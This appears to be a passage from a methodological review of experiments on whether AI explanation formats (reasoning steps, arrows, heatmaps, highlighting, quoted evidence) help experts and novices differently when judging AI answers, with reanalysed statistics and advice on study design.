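The judge term should let both starting accuracy and response to the format vary by judge. Leaving out the variation in response can make the results look more certain than they are. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated how well they understood charts with and without an AI explanation. The explanations raised ratings by 0.35 on average, but the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.49. If the effects follow a bell curve, the explanations lowered ratings for about a quarter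 of the participants. Ratings rose most among people who gave low ratings without an explanation.

The reply term should similarly allow replies to differ in difficulty, in how much the steps help, and in how much both of these depend on expertise. If researchers instead compare judges' average scores, their conclusion applies only to the replies they used. Differences between items can be large, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where items varied considerably in difficulty but participants hardly differed in ability.

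A model with all these terms may be too complicated for the software to fit to data from a dozen chemists. Judd and colleagues generally favour starting with the full model and, if it can't be fitted, dropping the most complicated terms that are plausibly zero. Researchers should report which terms they dropped. They should also convert the result back into percentage points by calculating the accuracy the model predicts for each group with each format. Otherwise, they will have tested the interaction in log-odds only because the software uses that scale.

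### Right and wrong AI answers

Overall accuracy may not show how a format affects judges. Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics questions, half of which were wrong. Judges who saw the model's full reasoning and judges who saw arguments for and against the answer were each right 60.4% of the time, but the two groups reached that accuracy in different ways.

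| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% |

The full reasoning mainly made people more willing to accept right answers, while the arguments on both sides seemed to help with right and wrong answers alike. Each format had 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the eight-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. But if the difference is real, the two formats would call for different decisions, and overall accuracy would not show this.

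The same problem affects the interaction. Suppose a format raises historians' acceptance rate by 15 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, without helping them tell the two apart, and leaves chemists unaffected. If half of the answers are right, the historians' accuracy does not change and the interaction is zero. If 80% are right, their accuracy rises by 9 points (0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 15) and the interaction is −9.

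Researchers can estimate effects separately for right and wrong AI answers by adding the answer's correctness to the statistical model and letting the other effects depend on it. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a model for an experiment in which people judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. The researchers included correctness because some explanations in their pilot study seemed to push people towards answering "human".

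Splitting the data makes each estimate less certain. With 20 replies, half of them wrong, 12 chemists provide only 120 judgements of wrong answers. It makes sense to name one main result in advance. The rejection of wrong answers is usually the best choice, because most formats are meant to protect people from overreliance.

### When only a dozen experts can be found

With 12 chemists, 48 historians and the variation assumed above, the results from the start of this section would look like this.

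| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Historians' gain | 12 points | 3 to 21 |
| Chemists' gain | 3 points | −12 to 18 |
| Interaction | −9 points | −27 to 9 |

(The true intervals would be slightly wider, because a dozen people give only a rough idea of how much chemists vary.)

The researchers can say that the steps helped the historians, but not that the steps failed to help the chemists. They also can't say whether the two groups responded differently or alike. *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* warns that a non-significant result from a low-power test is not strong evidence against a difference, and says researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter. If the researchers had chosen 10 points, they could rule out that the steps help chemists at least 10 points more than historians, but not that the steps help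 historians at least 10 points more than chemists.

Publishing the comparison is still reasonable. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* requires an interaction test for any definite claim that groups differ, but allows researchers with very small samples, as in studies of rare diseases, to point out possible differences without one. In *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain*, researchers knew their trial was too small for interaction tests, so they focused on the size of each difference and compared it with the smallest change that matters to patients. A study with a dozen experts could do the same and describe the interaction as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

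The researchers should also show each chemist's results separately, so readers can see if, for example, 11 chemists gained a little and one did far worse with the steps. If the chemists' written reasons show that several missed the peroxide because they were busy checking the arithmetic in the steps, that would be a good reason to test whether the format distracts experts, though it would be weak evidence of how often this happens.

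Finally, researchers should publish the replies, the instructions and every individual verdict so that other teams can repeat the study with their own chemists. If five teams each ran a study of this size with new replies, and their results averaged −9 points, the 95% interval would run from about −17 to −1. This would be good evidence that the steps help historians more, which no single team could get with only a dozen chemists.

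## What studies have found about formats and expertise

Research on teaching gives one reason to expect that a format could help historians and hinder chemists. Beginners usually learn more when they get detailed guidance, such as worked examples with every step explained. The benefit shrinks as learners advance, and in some experiments advanced learners do worse with the guidance than without it. Educational psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect* and have found it in subjects from accountancy to reading Shakespeare.

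The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new items at once. A beginner learning to calculate a yield has to keep track of the amounts, the ratio and the order of the steps. With a worked example, they have less to organise themselves. A chemist already has a routine for the calculation. If the text describes the same routine in different words, reading it and matching it to what they know takes up attention.

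A rival explanation is that advanced learners find the guidance dull and stop trying. If so, a bonus for accuracy should help. Letting experts skip the steps should help if the problem is working memory.

Advanced learners also tend to differ from beginners in more than knowledge, so in one experiment researchers assigned expertise at random to 93 students. All the students read an introduction to statistical methods and then used a data analysis program, but the "experts" read a version of the introduction with extra examples and illustrations. Within each group, some students also saw explanations in the program, such as what a regression coefficient means. The reversal appeared on questions where students had to apply what they had learned, but not on questions that tested their memory.

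A difference in knowledge can therefore produce the effect by itself. But these "experts" had only been given a better introduction than the novices, whereas a chemist has years more training in chemistry than a historian. Teaching experiments also test people after the guidance has been removed, while judges can see the format as they decide. Numbered steps might therefore help a chemist catch a mistake even if they teach the chemist nothing. The effect is a good reason to test formats on experts, but it is weak evidence about what those tests will find.

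### Arrows on chest X-rays

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. The second group are the novices here because they have little formal training in reading X-rays, though they often do it. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays, accompanied by written findings and a suggested diagnosis. The researchers labelled this advice as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Some X-rays also had arrows pointing to the area on which the suggested diagnosis was based.

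The analysis covered 222 of the doctors and six of the patients. The arrows raised the novices' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.4 points (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues concluded that the novices benefited considerably, while the effect on radiologists was not significant.

This is the comparison of p-values that the previous section warned against, and the published model has no term for the interaction between arrows and expertise. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 points for the novices and 2.2 for the radiologists. The estimated interaction is about −2 points, with a 95% interval from −9 to 5, so the arrows may have helped the radiologists as much as the novices.

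The choice of scale also affects this comparison. Without the arrows, the radiologists made fewer mistakes than the novices. Judging by the published averages, the arrows removed about a third of the radiologists' mistakes and a little over a quarter of the novices'.

Gaube and colleagues suggest that radiologists gained less because they were already close to a perfect score, or because they already knew from the written findings where to look. The results for the hardest patient fit the first explanation, since the arrows seemed to help radiologists there too, but one patient is weak evidence.

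A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct, so the arrows would have appeared to improve diagnosis even if they only made the advice more convincing. The researchers used only correct advice because, with just eight patients, one obvious mistake might have led doctors to dismiss the adviser altogether. But in their earlier experiment with the same patients, doctors often failed to reject wrong advice. The results show how arrows affect whether doctors accept correct advice, but the study did not test whether arrows also make wrong advice more convincing.

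### Tutors who knew no more than the novices

The tutoring study by Chen and colleagues did include wrong advice. Its judges, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, decided whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Good praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" would not count. Each judge assessed 20 examples in each of five interfaces. One interface had no AI help, one showed only the AI's verdict, and the other three added a written reason, highlighting in the text, or both. The AI's verdict was correct for 16 of the 20 examples.

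Unaided, the tutors were right 70% of the time and the novices 71%. With the AI's help, the novices averaged about 75% across the four interfaces and the tutors 72%. The reported rates of overreliance were 74% for the novices and 66% for the tutors, but these averages include the interface with no AI, where overreliance was impossible. The table separates the results with and without AI.

| Share of wrong verdicts | Tutors | Novices |
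|---|---|---|
| Where the AI was wrong, judges unaided | 52% | 54% |
| Where the AI was wrong, judges saw its verdict | 70% | 80% |
| Where the AI was right, judges unaided | 25% | 22% |
| Where the AI was right, judges saw its verdict | 18% | 11% |

Even without seeing the AI's verdict, judges erred on about half of the cases the AI got wrong, presumably because those cases were hard. Seeing the verdict raised the error rate on these cases by 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for novices. On cases the AI got right, seeing the verdict lowered the error rate by 7 points for tutors and about 11 for novices. The verdict therefore changed tutors' error rates roughly two-thirds as much as novices', whether it was right or wrong.

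Whether that caution pays depends on how good the AI is. If the error rates in the table stayed the same, the tutors would overtake the novices once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. (In practice, both groups would probably trust a worse AI less.)

The written reasons made judges more likely to follow wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. When the AI was wrong, tutors made errors on 66% of examples with the verdict alone, 75% with a written reason and 65% with highlighting. Neither format significantly changed overall accuracy, and both made judging slower. Tutors took about 6 seconds per example with the verdict alone and 10 to 12 seconds with an explanation.

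These results can be a poor guide to experts, because the tutors knew no more about this task than the novices did and would fail the check on unaided accuracy recommended earlier. Everyone had first completed a short course on effective praise, which may have removed any advantage the tutors had. The tutors were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39 for the novices. The study shows that people trained as tutors gave the AI less weight, but it can't show how better-informed judges would respond to a written reason.

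### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

In two other experiments, one format, a heatmap, clearly helped professionals. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to inspect 200 images of circuit boards and reject the defective ones. All the workers saw a photograph of a faultless board and an AI score from 0 to 100. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas the AI had flagged as possibly defective. In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

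The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often people accept sound items and how often they catch faulty ones. Only 14% of the images had a defect or lesion.

They also repeated the factory task with 288 members of the public recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Few studies come closer to the two-by-two design in the previous section.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
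|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Novices on the same task, balanced accuracy | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Factory workers, defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Novices on the same task, defects found | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Radiologists, balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists, lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |

The heatmaps raised the share of defects found by almost the same amount for factory workers and novices, 11 percentage points. The workers gained more in relative terms, since the heatmaps cut their missed defects by about 60% and the novices' by about a third. Neither measure shows any sign of expertise reversal.

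The novices were tested in a separate experiment, though, so they differed from the workers in more than expertise. The novices worked online and could earn a bonus, while the workers did the task at the factory for their normal pay. Of the 861 people who started the online study, only half were in the final sample, which included 142 who worked without AI help. The rest dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or were excluded for reasons such as approving every product.

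Novices could also do the task. Senoner and colleagues chose it for the public because anyone can compare a circuit board with a photograph of a faultless one, whereas healthy lungs vary too much for such a comparison. Experience still helped, but novices could see that a component was missing without understanding electronics.

The radiologists, by contrast, found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so their whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of the healthy X-rays with the score alone and 77% with the heatmap.

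Heatmaps also affected how people treated the AI's mistakes. Factory workers overruled 86% of its wrong predictions with the score alone and 97% with heatmaps, and the novices' rate rose from 66% to 79%. If a heatmap highlights a speck of dust, a person can see that the AI has mistaken it for a defect. But the radiologists' rate fell from 58% to 51%, so the heatmaps may have made them more willing to accept the AI's predictions, right or wrong. The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made only five mistakes in each set of images, so five different mistakes could have produced a different pattern.

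### Comparing the gains

None of the three studies reports a test of whether a format's effect differed between experts and novices, but their published figures allow a rough estimate of the difference. As before, a negative interaction means the format helped novices more.

| Format and task | Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows on X-rays, accuracy | 5.7 | 3.4 | −2 | −9 to 5 |
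| Heatmaps on circuit boards, balanced accuracy | 6.3 | 7.7 | 1 | −4 to 7 |
| Heatmaps on circuit boards, defects found | 11.3 | 11.0 | 0 | −10 to 9 |
| Written reasons for verdicts on praise, accuracy | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2 | −3 to 6 |
| Highlighting for verdicts on praise, accuracy | 2.0 | 0.4 | −2 | −6 to 3 |

(All figures are in percentage points. The intervals for praise assume that a person's scores with different formats are unrelated, which probably makes them too wide.)

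Every interval includes both zero and a difference of at least five points in one direction or the other, so these studies do not show that formats generally help novices more than experts, or that both groups benefit equally. They are evidence against a large reversal for arrows and heatmaps. If arrows helped novices by 5.7 points and hurt radiologists by the same amount, the interaction would be about −11, outside the interval.

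The two radiology results also look less contradictory when the sizes of the gains are compared. Heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 4.7 points and arrows improved accuracy by a similar 3.4 points, though only the gain from heatmaps was significant.

The smaller study *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) tested two formats on 11 physicians and 10 medical students who were diagnosing broken forearms in children. One format recommended and defended a diagnosis and treatment. The other only gave feedback on the diagnosis the user proposed. When the system was wrong, the students seemed to do worse with the second format, while the physicians did slightly better with it. The difference was 0.57 standard deviations, but with so few participants, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4. Even the direction is uncertain, because the description of the scores in a note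 with the results is the opposite of what their formula implies.

### Misleading explanations and plain evidence

Researchers can learn more about why a format helps by deliberately introducing errors into it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help and some of the explanations did not match the picture. The incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. This makes sense if novices rely on explanations for facts they don't know. For example, if an explanation cites a bird's striped wing as proof that it belongs to a species that has plain wings, a birdwatcher would notice the mistake, but a novice would come to believe that the species has striped wings.

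*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* also describes a similar experiment on architectural styles, in which incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task even after the AI stopped helping.

If wrong explanations mislead novices, it may be safer to show them evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Jain and colleagues tested this in their study of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They showed different groups of online workers different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The table covers the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about.

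| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure can be calculated from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5% on these sentences. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made workers much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. It was the only one of the nine kinds of help tested that significantly improved accuracy. Workers shown two opposing arguments scored 65%, slightly below the score with no help.

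All of these workers came from a general pool, and the study had no group of experts in the subjects of the sentences. A sentence similar to those in the study stated that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. A biologist would already know this and might gain nothing from a quotation. But on a disputed claim, the biologist might gain more than anyone, because they can tell a good source from a bad one.

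A later round of the same research suggests that AI assistance may help less as judges improve. By then, many workers from the pool had practised fact-checking, and their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74%. The quotations no longer helped significantly. The AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70% (p = 0.004), although it had not lowered overall accuracy in the earlier round.

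This looks like expertise reversal, but the practice was not randomly assigned, and the people who kept coming back may have been the most able or the most interested. The drop in the benefit of quotations is also small enough that it could be due to chance. Finally, being practiced at looking things up is different from knowing a subject.

Researchers can also vary expertise by changing the material. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, asked 96 people about an AI that recognises handwritten digits and explains its decisions by showing similar examples. Some of the digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and others were from Kannada, an Indian script. People's response times and their views of how correct and helpful the system was differed greatly between the two. This method avoids having to recruit specialists, but lifelong familiarity with digits may not resemble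 a chemist's training. Finding an explanation helpful also doesn't mean that a person judges more accurately.

### Why a format might help one group more

A format might help novices more than experts for three main reasons. It may supply knowledge that only novices lack, experts may find it redundant, or experts may override good advice.

The first explanation fits the most evidence, as long as "knowledge" includes knowing where to look. It accounts for why wrong explanations harmed non-experts in the bird experiment, and it can also explain why heatmaps helped both factory workers and novices. An experienced worker knows what a missing component looks like, but does not know in advance which corner of the board to check. A format should help experts whenever it gives them information they lack, including where to look.

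Redundancy has strong support in research on teaching but only weak support in studies of AI answer verification. It may explain why the radiologists gained slightly less from arrows when they already had written findings, but their high scores or chance could also explain this. The practised fact-checkers are a better example, because the AI's full output made them less accurate. However, they may have followed its wrong verdicts, which would be overreliance rather than redundancy.

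Some evidence also supports the idea that experts override good advice. The tutors rejected more of the AI's correct verdicts than the novices did, but they were not really experts. The radiologists who saw only a score are a better example. They overrode 28% of the AI's correct predictions, while the factory workers overrode only about 6%. This may be partly because radiologists prefer a false alarm to a missed lesion, so they flagged healthy lungs that the AI had cleared.

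With heatmaps, the radiologists overrode only 18% of the correct predictions. So if experts override good advice because they can't see the reason for it, a format that shows the reason could help them more than it helps novices, who would have accepted the advice anyway. This explanation can therefore predict either result, depending on what the format adds.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by adding to a study of numbered steps. Before showing the AI's answer, they could ask each judge how many molecules of peroxide the reaction needs. If the steps help only people who didn't know, they are supplying missing knowledge. A second version of the study could let judges skip steps. If chemists do better when they can skip steps, redundancy is probably the problem. Researchers could detect overriding by separating the results for right and wrong answers, because chemists who distrust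 the AI should become less accurate only when its answer is right.

### Proofs, code and long written answers

The experts and novices in these studies judged images and short texts, usually within seconds. The table shows what each explanation predicts for answers that take longer to check.

| | Proofs | Code | Long written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format supplies missing knowledge | Definitions help students, and marking a doubtful step helps mathematicians | Comments help beginners, and a failing test helps everyone | Quotations help novices, and marking doubtful claims helps both groups |
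| Experts find it redundant | Mathematicians tire of routine steps and may skim the hard one | Programmers waste time on comments that restate the code | Specialists lose time on background they know |
| Experts override good advice | Mathematicians reject a valid proof that takes an unfamiliar route | Programmers trust their own reading until somebody runs the code | Specialists reject a sound claim that contradicts what they were taught |

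The results from images seem least likely to carry over to proofs. Once a heatmap points to a missing component, almost anyone can see that it is missing. If an AI marks the fourth step of a proof as doubtful, a mathematician can check whether it follows from the third, but a historian can only decide whether to believe the AI. The same kind of format that helped factory workers and the public equally could therefore help only experts with proofs. To help the historian, it would have to explain the step in terms they understand, which could take a course for research mathematics.

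Code falls somewhere in between, because people can run it. If a format includes an input on which the program fails, a beginner who knows what the output should be can run the program and see that it is wrong. This should help both beginners and experts, and a programmer who distrusts the AI has less reason to ignore a test they can repeat. Comments are riskier, because a beginner who cannot read a function will probably believe a comment that falsely says it sorts a list, like the non-experts who saw false explanations of birds.

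Omissions are also a problem for formats that highlight parts of what is being checked. Factory workers could spot a missing component because they had a picture of a complete board. ChatGPT's reply about the adipic acid report never mentioned the shortage of peroxide, so there was no sentence to highlight. Chemists already have a sense of what a complete check should cover, but historians would need the format to provide this, perhaps as a list. Chemists would find the list redundant, but they could skip it.

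People may read only the highlighted passages of a 20-page report, whereas a heatmap on an image of a circuit board rarely stops them from seeing the rest, because they can glance at the whole board in five seconds. Suppose an AI highlights 70% of the false claims in a report, and specialists and novices check only the highlighted passages. Specialists who reject 90% of the false claims they check would catch 63% of all the false claims, and novices who reject 80% would catch 56%. If the specialists would have caught 75% by reading the whole report, and the novices 40%, highlighting raises the share that novices catch by 16 percentage points and lowers the share that specialists catch by 12.
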